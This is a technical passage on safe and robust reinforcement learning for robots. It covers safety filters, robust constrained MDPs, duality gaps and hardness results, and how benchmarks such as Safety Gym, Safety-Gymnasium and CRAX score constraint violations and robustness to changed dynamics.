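Suppose a robot has to stay within 10 cm of the centre line of a corridor, and uneven wheels push it sideways by up to 1 cm per step. Without correction, the error could reach 10 cm after ten steps, leaving the planner no room. If the robot corrects half of its error at each step, the error never exceeds 2 cm, because half of 2 cm plus a new push of 1 cm is 2 cm. The planned path therefore has to stay within 8 cm of the centre line. The correction also uses up to 1 cm of sideways steering per step, so if the robot can steer 5 cm per step, the plan may use only 4 cm. The same method covers errors in mass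 or friction, as long as the engineer can bound their effect on the next state.

### Robust invariant sets

A model predictive controller looks only a short way ahead. If it plans 0.2 seconds at a time, a robot moving at 2 m/s considers only the next 0.4 m, so the wall first appears in the plan when the robot can no longer stop. Tightening the limit does not solve this by itself. The engineer also needs a robust invariant set, a set $S$ of allowed states in which the robot can always remain:

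$$\text{for every } x\in S \text{ there is an input } u \text{ with } f(x,u)\in S \text{ for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ contains all the dynamics in the uncertainty set, including disturbances. If every short plan has to end in $S$, the controller always has a safe way to continue.

For the braking robot at distance $y$ from the wall and speed $v$, the set consists of the states with

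$$\frac{v^2}{2\times 3}\le y .$$

At 2 m/s and 0.6 m from the wall, the robot hasn't touched the wall but is already outside $S$, because it cannot stop in time on the floor where braking is weakest. The cart-pole has similar states near the end of its track. If the pole leans outwards there, the cart must move outwards to catch it and may run out of track.

A larger uncertainty set makes $S$ smaller. If braking could fall to 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s would have to stay at least a metre from the wall. For some systems and uncertainty sets, $S$ is empty, and no policy can provide the guarantee. Computing $S$ is difficult for complex robots. A quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each would have $10^{24}$ points, so engineers often settle for a smaller set that they can describe with a formula.

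### Safety filters

A robust invariant set can protect a robot whose policy was trained without any constraint. At each step, a safety filter takes the input $\pi(x)$ that the policy proposes and solves

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,u)\in S \text{ for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

If the proposed input keeps the robot in $S$ under all these dynamics, the filter leaves that input unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest input that does.

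Many filters describe the set with a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside $S$ and negative outside. In continuous time, the filter requires

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin $h$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

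For the braking robot, $h = y - v^2/6$. With $\alpha = 6$ per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the margin one metre from the wall is 0.333 m, and the robot does not have to brake yet. At 0.8 m the margin is 0.133 m, and the condition requires a deceleration of at least 1.8 m/s². On the floor in the set where braking is weakest, full braking gives 3 m/s², so the filter requires 60 per cent of full braking. It would raise a policy's braking from 20 per cent to 60, but would leave braking of 70 per cent unchanged.

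A filter can solve its optimisation problem correctly at every step and still not be robust. One that uses only the nominal dynamics and intervenes at the last moment starts full braking 0.5 m from the wall. If the floor allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s.

The filter also does not improve the return. A policy that keeps driving at the wall will stop in front of it and may stay there, because it was never trained to turn around. The robot then satisfies the constraint robustly without performing the task robustly. Separating the two is also useful in practice, because one team can build the filter from the limit and the uncertainty set while another trains the policy.

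### The robust constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning puts both requirements into a single problem for the policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} J_C(\pi,P)\le d .$$

This is the robust constrained Markov decision process. Because the threshold applies to each floor separately, a policy that collides every time on a rare slippery floor no longer satisfies the constraint. The constraint still bounds only an average over runs, so unless $d$ is zero, it is weaker than requiring the robot to stay in an invariant set.

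The worst-case return and the worst-case constraint cost can come from different dynamics. Suppose a robot earns return by covering distance and incurs constraint cost by exceeding a speed limit, on a floor that may slope either way. A policy has a return of 6 and a constraint cost of 1 uphill, and a return of 10 and a constraint cost of 3 downhill. In the robust problem, the policy has a return of 6 and a constraint cost of 3, although neither slope produces both values.

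A single penalised reward would hide this. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the worst-case reward and worst-case cost combine to a score of 6 − 3 = 3. But a learner that subtracts the penalty from the reward before looking for the worst floor gets 5 uphill and 7 downhill, so it rates the policy at 5. In an ordinary constrained process the two calculations agree, because there is only one version of the dynamics. According to Wang and colleagues, the main difference in the robust case is that the weighted sum of two worst-case totals is generally not the worst-case total of any single reward.

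*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the joint problem also has no general counterpart to the usual iteration, which picks the best input in each state from the current values. That iteration works for constrained problems and for robust problems separately. The paper gives an exception, an uncertainty set in which the adversary can redirect the robot to any state with a fixed probability.

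Early methods, including one that Mankowitz and colleagues published in 2020, estimated the worst-case totals and then updated the policy with an ordinary learning rule. But the worst dynamics change when the policy changes, so such an update may not improve the worst case. In 2022, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a primal-dual method, a version of the Lagrangian method that uses the true gradient of the worst-case totals. They proved that the method converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, but not that the resulting policy is the best one. They also proved that this policy meets the constraint under every dynamics in the set.

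*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) does not use the multiplier. Each update first searches near the current policy for one with a higher worst-case return, then projects the result back towards the policies that meet the robust constraint. During an update, the method uses the worst dynamics for the old policy, which is a reasonable approximation if the step is small. The theory allows continuous states. It bounds the violation at every update, including for the policies used during training, but does not guarantee that there is no violation.

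### The failure of strong duality

Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, the property that made the two calculations for the warehouse robot agree at 8. When it holds, the value of the constrained problem equals the minimum of the best penalised score over all multipliers. Robust decision processes without constraints have a similar property. Grand-Clément proves that for standard rectangular uncertainty sets, the value is the same whether the designer or the adversary commits first.

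The usual proof of duality for constrained processes considers the share of time each policy spends in each state. If the dynamics are fixed, these shares form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable patterns is also achievable. Under worst-case dynamics, each policy faces its own adversary, and Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the set is not convex. The example ruled out the usual proof but left open whether duality could fail.

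Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that it can, using an example with two states, which one can think of as a robot's workplace and its charger. The robot earns 1 for each step at work and nothing at the charger, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted total of steps at the charger. At work, the robot can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability $p$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step at the charger, the robot returns to work.

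The worst $p$ for the return is 0.25, because the robot then leaves work most often. The worst $p$ for the constraint is 0.75, because it then reaches the charger least often. With a discount of 0.5 and a probability $q$ of trying to leave, the two worst-case totals are

$$\text{work}=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,q},\qquad \text{charging}=\frac{0.125\,q}{0.5+0.0625\,q}.$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required charging total of 1, but no policy can reach that total because the second formula never exceeds 2/9. A requirement of 0.1 is achievable and still produces a gap. With this requirement, the robot must try to leave with a probability of at least 8/19 (about 0.42), and its best worst-case return is 1.727.

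The Lagrangian method multiplies the charging total minus 0.1 by $\lambda$ and adds the result to the return. At $\lambda = 2.45$, never leaving and always trying to leave both score 1.755, while the correct policy scores only 1.727. No other multiplier brings the highest score below 1.755. A learner that maximises this score therefore moves towards either never leaving, which means it never charges, or always trying to leave, which charges more than necessary and reduces the worst-case return to 1.455.

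If $p$ were known, the duality gap would disappear. The robot is always in one of the two places, so the work and charging totals would add up to 2. The trade-off between them would be a straight line, and using the multiplier would give the correct value. But the two worst cases use different values of $p$, which bends the line into a curve that dips between its ends. The resulting gap is less than 2 per cent in this example. The example proves that duality can fail, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be on a real robot.

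Zhang and colleagues restored duality by allowing policies that pick one fixed behaviour at random before each run and follow it throughout. Here the robot could never leave in 55 per cent of runs and always try to leave in the other 45. Its worst-case charging total then averages exactly 0.1 and its return averages 1.755, which closes the gap. But in more than half of runs, the robot doesn't charge at all. This may be acceptable if the constraint is a monthly energy budget, but it would be a poor way to limit collisions.

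Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that duality can fail even under a single known dynamics if the constraint limits the highest cost in a run instead of the total cost. In their two-state example, a robot can stop for a reward of 4, or continue for a reward of 8 and a constraint cost of 0.5 per step. The expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4. With a discount of 0.9, the best memoryless policy has a return of 25.7, while the Lagrangian calculation gives 64.8.

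Memory explains the difference. After the robot continues once, its peak cost is 0.5, and continuing again cannot raise it. A memoryless policy has to risk stopping at every step, whereas a policy that remembers having continued could stop at the first step with probability 0.2 and otherwise continue forever, which would earn exactly 64.8.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a robust method without a multiplier on a simulated cart-pole with randomly varying gravity. The cart incurred constraint cost when it moved more than 1 unit from the centre, but the cost threshold was 2, which allowed it to move almost 2 units away. In tests with stronger variation than in training, the robust policy had a peak cost of zero, while a Lagrangian policy trained under fixed gravity exceeded the threshold. A policy trained with the robust method's objective but under fixed gravity stayed below the threshold,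 so the objective alone was enough to pass this test.

### Searching without a multiplier

Even where duality holds, a learner may fail to find the solution. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two possible dynamics, in which a change of policy improves the return under one but worsens the constraint cost under the other. The two gradients cancel, so the learner stops at a policy far from the best.

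Their alternative, the epigraph form, treats the return as another constraint. The algorithm picks a target for the return and searches for a policy that meets both the target and the limits. It raises the target if it finds one and lowers the target otherwise. Each policy update follows only the requirement with the largest shortfall, so gradients are no longer summed and cannot cancel each other. The paper presented this as the first method guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for the joint problem.

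The guarantee was wrong, and the paper now opens with an erratum. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states and two possible dynamics. One policy has a worst-case score of 0.1 and another has 0.505, where lower is better, but every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case score, so gradient descent that starts there stays nearby. Improving the score under one of the dynamics requires the opposite change to improving it under the other, which is another form of the conflict between gradients.

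The 2026 paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained process is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular and finite, so the difficulty isn't specific to one algorithm. Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is also NP-hard. This decision is easier with only one limit and a rectangular set, because a designer can minimise the worst-case constraint cost as an ordinary robust problem and compare the result with the threshold. It becomes hard with several limits, each of which may have its own worst dynamics. Robots commonly have several, such as limits on position, speed and motor torque.

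Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient methods work if each policy has a single worst-case dynamics, or if one set of worst-case action values dominates all the others. A designer can enforce the first condition by penalising the adversary for departing from the nominal dynamics, but this changes the problem being solved.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, which Ma and colleagues proposed after their counterexample, records the return of the latest acceptable policy. If the current policy violates a limit by more than a tolerance, the next update reduces that violation. If the limits hold but the return is too far below the recorded value, the update improves the return. Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy and records its return. After $T$ updates, the shortfall in return is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest distance between two dynamics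 in the uncertainty set.

The first version of the paper omitted the second term, and a discussion on the review site OpenReview revealed the mistake. More training cannot remove this term, and it grows with the uncertainty set, so the guarantee weakens as the dynamics become more uncertain, which is when it matters most. Ma and colleagues add that constrained training on the nominal dynamics alone should have the same kind of error, so their theorem doesn't establish an advantage for robust training. The evidence for such an advantage comes from simulations, including a grid where the shortest path risks constraint violations on slippery ground and a longer path avoids them.

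In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) removed the search over targets. Their method scales down the objective and always improves whichever is worse, the scaled objective or the largest violation. They prove that it finds a near-optimal policy that meets every limit, assuming, among other things, that one policy is best for this combined objective from every starting state. The general problem is NP-hard, so these assumptions must fail on some problems unless P equals NP.

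These negative results concern finding the best policy. Checking a given policy is much easier, because algorithms can efficiently compute its worst-case totals for finite uncertainty sets and many rectangular ones. A designer can therefore train a policy by any method and then test whether it meets the limits across the uncertainty set. If training stopped at a poor solution that passes the test, the policy earns less return but still meets the limits. For neural networks on continuous states, however, the worst-case totals are only estimates.

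### Whether safety is a single property

The joint problem supports an objection to dividing safety into robustness and constraint satisfaction. No robot operates under exactly the nominal dynamics, so a limit that holds only under those dynamics does little to protect a person in the robot's path. A constraint that fails on a slightly different floor does not guarantee safety. On this view, only robust constraint satisfaction counts as safety, and scoring its parts separately is artificial.

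A policy can pass separate tests of robustness and constraint satisfaction and still be unsafe, which strengthens the objection. Suppose the braking robot's return depends only on how fast it reaches a mark 0.5 m from the wall. It drives there at 2 m/s and then brakes as hard as it can. On the nominal floor it never hits the wall, so it passes the constraint test. Its return is the same on every floor, so it passes the robustness test. But it hits the wall on every floor with less grip than the nominal one. Only a test that counts collisions under changed dynamics would detect this.

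A joint test of robustness and constraint satisfaction is still more useful when it reports return and constraint cost separately. Ganguly and colleagues tested several policies on a simulated cart-pole with random noise in the state and a limit of 200 on the constraint cost. An ordinary constrained policy, trained without this noise, had a return of 495 and a constraint cost of 295. Their robust policy had almost the same return and a cost of 178. The epigraph method had a cost of only 54, but its return was 115. The first two policies would look equally good on return alone, and a verdict of safe or unsafe would not distinguish the last two. With both scores, an engineer can see that the first policy needs to lower its constraint cost and the third needs to balance the pole better.

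A joint guarantee still depends on the limit and the uncertainty set that the designer chose. Suppose someone spills oil in front of the robot that brakes at 0.667 m, and its deceleration falls to 2.5 m/s². The robot then needs 0.8 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. The proof was correct and the limit was in the right place, but the uncertainty set was too small. Enlarging the set to include this floor would make the robot brake earlier everywhere, and it would still hit the wall on a slippery enough floor. To find out what happens outside the assumed set, a designer has to test the robot there with held-out perturbations and measure both violations and return.

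## How benchmarks score constraint satisfaction

The constraint-satisfaction benchmarks measure both violations and return, but they test each policy with the same robot and physics as in training. They differ mainly in which violations they count and how many they allow.

### Safety Gym and its limit of 25

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym because papers on constrained learning used different tasks and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button, and pushing a box to a goal. Each combination of robot and task has two densities of obstacles, for a total of 18 environments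 with constraints. Nine more have no obstacles, so that researchers can check whether a method learns the task at all.

The obstacles include hazards (circles on the floor that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Pressing a wrong button also counts as a violation. The constraint cost is 1 for any step with a violation and 0 for every other step, so brushing against one vase counts the same as hitting three at once.

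Safety Gym reports this cost separately from the reward. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer who combines the two cannot calculate the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

Each attempt at a task, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues score the final policy on its average return per episode and its average constraint cost per episode. Over $n$ test episodes of $T$ steps, the average constraint cost is

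$$\hat J_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_{i,t},$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of episode $i$. It estimates the expected cumulative cost that a constrained decision process bounds, without the discount. A third score, the cost rate, covers violations during training. In their experiments the limit on $\hat J_C$ is 25, or 2.5 per cent of the steps. A policy above the limit ranks below every policy that meets it, whatever its return.

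The first results show why return and overshoot, the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, have to be scored separately. Ray and colleagues compared each method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the constraint cost. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 24 per cent of plain PPO's return and 2.6 per cent of its overshoot. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update, had 78 per cent of the return but also 59 per cent of the overshoot. CPO would look much better if only return were reported, whereas overshoot alone would make PPO with a multiplier look almost perfect even on Doggo, where its return was close to zero.

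### Other robots and other limits

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) provides 16 environments built on a free physics engine, with a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant as the robots. They circle inside a boundary, gather apples while avoiding bombs, reach goals among obstacles, or run along a corridor under a speed limit. The cost limit is 25 in nine environments, 10 in three and 0.2 in the four gathering tasks. Episodes last between 250 and 1,000 steps, so the same limit can be stricter for one robot than for another. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 allows the ball to violate the constraint in 10 per cent of its steps and the ant in 2.5 per cent.

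In Gronauer's tests, TRPO (an older algorithm related to PPO) with a Lagrange multiplier did better than three other constrained methods in 10 of the 16 environments. It still exceeded the limit in three. These figures are favourable because Gronauer searched a grid of settings for each task and reported the best result. No single combination of settings reliably met the limits on every task.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of robots to include swimmers, walkers, a humanoid, arms and a drone. Its 72 test suites also include tasks such as chasing moving targets and keeping intruders out of a protected area. Some obstacles float in the air, and others, called ghosts, move slowly towards the robot. Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every constrained method, and found that CPO and Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching it. Methods with a learned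 safety filter worked well on simple robots such as a three-joint arm, but poorly on the ant.

GUARD also reports each method's constraint cost as a fraction of the cost of unconstrained TRPO, which makes some results hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues replaced fixed hazards with ghosts, TRPO's own cost rose on every robot. Most constrained methods then had lower relative costs, and the paper concludes that they are resilient to harder constraints. But a method's relative cost can fall just because TRPO's cost has risen. For example, if a policy's cost rises from 10 to 15 while TRPO's rises from 50 to 100, the policy's relative cost falls from 0.2 to 0.15 even though it violates the constraint more often.

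Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They added a racing car and an ant, speed limits for walking robots, and a pair of robotic hands in which one finger joint may use only half its range. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments and divided each average cost by the limit of 25, so a score above 1 is a violation.

Some of these tasks were nearly impossible to complete within the cost limit. In CarButton1, a two-wheeled robot has to press buttons while avoiding hazards and gremlins. Only two of the eight constrained methods kept their cost below 25, and of those, one had about 1 per cent of PPO's return and the other had a negative return.

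The limit of 25 has become a convention. Ray and colleagues used it only in their own experiments and left the choice of threshold to whoever designs the system. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 25 as the "native" limit of Safety-Gymnasium.

### What an average hides

An average constraint cost doesn't reveal how the violations are spread over episodes. Two further scores help. The first is the share of time in violation, and the second is the share of episodes with any violation:

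$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[c_{i,t}>0],\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_{i,t}>0\Big].$$

$\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives these scores for the two cart policies introduced at the start, again with 500-step episodes and a cost of 1 per violating step.

| Score | 25 steps in every episode | 500 steps in one episode of twenty |
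|---|---|---|
| Average constraint cost | 25 | 25 |
| Share of time in violation | 5% | 5% |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 5% |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

If the cost represents wear on a gearbox, the two policies may be equally good. If it represents contact with a person, the first robot touches someone in every episode, while the second does so in only one of twenty but stays in contact for that whole episode. The last row of the table is conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Ray and colleagues mention it as a possible constraint but did not use it in their benchmark.

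When each violating step has a cost of 1, an episode with a violation has a total cost between 1 and $T$. The share of episodes with a violation therefore lies between $\hat J_C/T$ and $\hat J_C$, and cannot exceed 1. At Safety Gym's limit of 25 in 1,000 steps, this share could be anything from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The upper bound is useful only when $\hat J_C$ is below 1. For example, Gronauer's limit of 0.2 for the gathering tasks allows a violation in at most one episode in five if each bomb has a cost of 1.

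Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit is the wrong requirement when any violation would be a catastrophe. They accept positive limits for wear or battery use, but they see no acceptable number of collisions with people. Their condition is

$$\Pr\big(c_t>0 \text{ for some } t\big)=0 .$$

Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero guarantees this condition, so methods designed for average costs can still be used. But they often perform badly when the cost limit is zero. According to Wagner and colleagues, existing methods that learn without a model of the dynamics tend to either violate the constraint or achieve very little of the task.

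No finite test can confirm that the probability is zero. After 128 episodes without a violation, the true share of episodes with violations could still be as high as 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Rare, long violations also make the average unreliable. In ten test episodes, the second cart policy has a 60 per cent chance of no violations. Over 128 episodes, its measured average has a standard error of about 10, so the policy would meet a limit of 25 about half the time.

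Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all their constrained methods kept average costs within the limit on the speed-limit tasks. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a mean cost of 24.4 over the six single-robot tasks, which is within the limit, but its cost on the humanoid was 59.85, more than twice the limit.

### Violations during training

Whether violations during training matter depends on where the robot learns. Ray and colleagues expected robots to train increasingly in the real world, where every collision does damage. Gronauer, like Wagner and colleagues, assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and so scores only the trained policy.

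For training, Ray and colleagues use the cost rate

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{total constraint cost during training}}{\text{total number of training steps}} .$$

If the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. The rate includes violations in episodes that stay within the limit, because these can also cause harm. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish steady costs from large swings. In a very long training run, low costs later on can also offset a dangerous start.

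Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, instead measure the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit:

$$\frac{1}{d\,(t_1-t_0)}\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\max\big(\hat J_C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

Here $\hat J_C(t)$ is the average cost of the policy after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit, and training lasts from $t_0$ to $t_1$. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 throughout training, while another alternates evenly between 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but Tomilin and colleagues' score is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The score would also be 0 for a policy that incurred no cost, because it ignores costs within the limit, which the cost rate counts.

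In one CRAX task, a humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit. At the easiest level, all four constrained methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues analysed met the cost limit of 25 by the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O, which increases a penalty while the policy violates the limit, exceeded it the most, by an average of more than 25.

The training score is also relevant to the disputed benefit of Stooke and colleagues' multiplier controller. At the easiest level, the controller overshot the limit less during training than the ordinary multiplier did on every task where either method violated it. However, the ordinary multiplier's final policies met the limit more often across the whole benchmark, so a method can be safer during training but less reliable afterwards.

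### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control. Wagner and colleagues used it in 2025, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of its tasks. The 2026 paper first checks which methods meet the limit of 25, then compares their returns. On CarButton, one variant of the paper's method, with a fixed penalty weight, either missed the limit or lost most of its return.

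Bullet-Safety-Gym is also still used. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports negligible violations for its own method on every task except CarReach, while most of the other methods oscillated around the limit. The paper set the limit to 25 for every task, whereas Gronauer had used 10 for CarReach, so the two sets of CarReach results aren't directly comparable. Researchers who study learning from recorded data also use these suites. A project page on PyPI, the Python software index, lists 38 datasets from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and a driving simulator.

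CRAX is newer than Safety-Gymnasium, and its peak simulation speed was 25 to 180 times higher in three tasks that the two share. It has eight robots and eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Higher levels add hazards, lower a ceiling, reduce a speed limit or forbid more of a six-legged robot's feet from touching the ground. Some costs grow with the depth of the violation, such as how far a foot lands inside a hazard, so a cost of 25 no longer always means 25 steps with a violation. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 episodes, is below 25.

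No method was best at both return and constraint satisfaction. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the highest return among the safe policies in 8 cases, more than any other method, but it was safe in only 17. PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier was safe in 23 cases and had the highest return in 2. FOCOPS, which bounds the expected cost while limiting the size of each policy update, was safe in 20 and had the highest return in 6.

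Plain PPO, which ignores the constraint cost, was still safe in 3 of the 24 cases. At the easiest level, it met the limit both when a humanoid had to move under a low ceiling and when a two-legged walker had to step around hazards. A method that passes these two tests may therefore not have responded to the constraint.

Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest level, using different random seeds, and calculated how precise the average scores were. With two runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the score in either direction. With three runs, the margin fell to 40 per cent, and with five to 22 per cent. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment and Gronauer used four, so small differences in their results for single tasks may be due to chance.

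Settings unrelated to constraints can also change the ranking. In a CRAX task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on how far PPO can change the policy in one update. The returns of three constrained methods rose from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

### The same dynamics in training and testing

Ray and colleagues, who designed Safety Gym, call robustness to distributional shift (a difference between the conditions in training and in use) a key issue for safety. The simulator rearranges the obstacles at random before every episode to make robots generalise. But the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts, and the robot doesn't change. Ray and colleagues also suggest two transfer experiments, one with new safety requirements and one with a new task, but neither changes mass, friction or outside forces.

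The later suites follow the same pattern. Gronauer states that the robot and the number and types of obstacles stay constant while their positions change. The standard GUARD suites differ in task, robot, and the number and type of obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium moves the goal to a random place each time the robot reaches it. In CRAX, a researcher could train a policy at one level and test it at another, but this would change the limits, the obstacles or the task, not the robot's mass or the floor's friction. Gremlins and ghosts move during an episode, but the robot meets them in training too. By contrast, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) includes disturbances to a robot's inputs, measurements and inertial properties.

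The limit-based suites therefore estimate $J_C(\pi,\bar P)$, the constraint cost under the nominal dynamics. A low score is good evidence that the policy can keep its average cost down in new layouts similar to those in training, but it gives no direct evidence about a heavier robot or a more slippery floor. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer well to complex real-world applications. The braking robot that stops exactly at the wall, with no margin for a loss of grip, would have a constraint cost of zero in such a test, even if the simulator moved the wall before every episode.

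The usual ranking favours policies with little margin. Among policies that meet the cost limit, the one with the highest return ranks first, with no credit for staying further below the limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with SAC, an algorithm that reuses older experience, and gave both a Lagrange multiplier. Both met the cost limit of 25 on a task where a robot drives to goals and on another where an ant runs under a speed limit. PPO used most of the allowed cost and had the higher return, while SAC's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4. SAC's policies might cope better with an extra load, but the benchmark doesn't test this and ranks them lower.

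## How benchmarks score robustness

A robustness test changes the robot or its surroundings after training and measures how much of the return remains. Few of these tests also count constraint violations, and benchmarks that measure constraint cost under unchanged dynamics don't test robustness.

### What testers change

Most tests change a physical parameter, such as pole length, torso mass, floor friction or motor strength, and usually keep the new value fixed for a whole episode. Forces on the body, by contrast, are intermittent. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, pushes a simulated one-legged robot with 60 N for 12 steps out of every 250.

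Other changes affect the signals between the policy and the robot. The motors may receive the policy's commands with added noise or a few steps late. Measurements may be noisy, offset or delayed, and a sensor may stick at its last value. The robot's mechanics stay the same, but the policy has to act on a wrong or outdated state. On the cart-pole with a one-metre pole, a delay of 0.08 seconds lets a small lean grow by more than a third before the correction arrives.

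Testers can also vary the starting state. A cart-pole can begin with its pole leaning, and a robot arm can begin farther from the door it has to open.

### Sweeping a parameter

In the usual test, an experimenter trains a policy under the nominal dynamics, freezes it, and then changes one parameter of the dynamics in steps. The robot runs several episodes at each value, and the experimenter plots the average return against the parameter. For the cart-pole, the curve would typically be high around a pole length of one metre and fall on both sides. A more robust policy keeps its return over a wider range of lengths. The policy must not learn during the sweep, or the curve would also depend on how quickly it adapts.

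*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-training evaluation. In-training evaluation applies the disturbance during training as well, so the disturbance is no longer held out and the test measures whether a method can learn despite it. Gu and colleagues tried both on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adding random noise to its measurements or inputs. The returns of standard algorithms fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the noise began only after training.

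### The Real-World RL suite

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Its Real-World RL suite reproduces most of them in simulation. The suite's eight tasks are to swing up or balance the pole of a cart-pole, make a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot walk or run, and make a humanoid stand or walk.

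The tester can change three or four physical parameters on each robot. On the cart-pole, these are the pole's length and mass and the damping of the hinge and the track. On the legged robots, they include limb lengths, joint damping and friction with the ground. A scheduler picks a new value every episode or every few episodes. It can draw the values independently, vary them in a random walk, or raise them gradually and then reset them to imitate a part that wears out and is replaced. The suite can also delay inputs, measurements and rewards, add noise, repeat inputs, and make sensor readings freeze or drop to zero.

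Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies without any of these disturbances and then swept each physical parameter. The returns changed, and many policies failed completely at some values. A second experiment combined mild versions of the disturbances. Inputs and measurements arrived three steps late, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, sensors occasionally failed, and the pole's length varied between 0.9 and 1.1. The learning algorithms had coped well with each of these alone, but the combination reduced the return of one algorithm, D4PG, from 860 to 482 on the cart-pole and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. Because D4PG also trained under the combined disturbances, these drops measure how much harder it is to learn in such conditions, not how much a finished policy loses when conditions change.

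The suite also sets constraints and records at every step whether the robot meets each one. On the cart-pole, they limit the cart's position, its acceleration, and the pole's angular velocity when the pole is nearly upright. The legged robots must keep their joint angles and velocities within limits and their torsos upright. Some also have constraints on the force on their feet or on dangerous falls.

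A safety coefficient between 0 and 1 determines how easily the robot violates these constraints. A value of 1 gives the standard limits, smaller values tighten them, and 0 probably makes the task impossible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried values from 1 down to 0.1 with a learner that ignored the constraints, and violations became more frequent as the coefficient fell. On the cart-pole, violations occurred mainly while the cart was swinging back and forth to raise the pole.

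In another test, the learner maximised a mixed reward,

$$r_m=(1-\alpha)\,r_b+\alpha\, r_c,$$

where $r_b$ is the task reward and $r_c$ the number of constraints satisfied at that step. Violations fell quickly as $\alpha$ increased, but giving the constraints too much weight reduced the return on the task.

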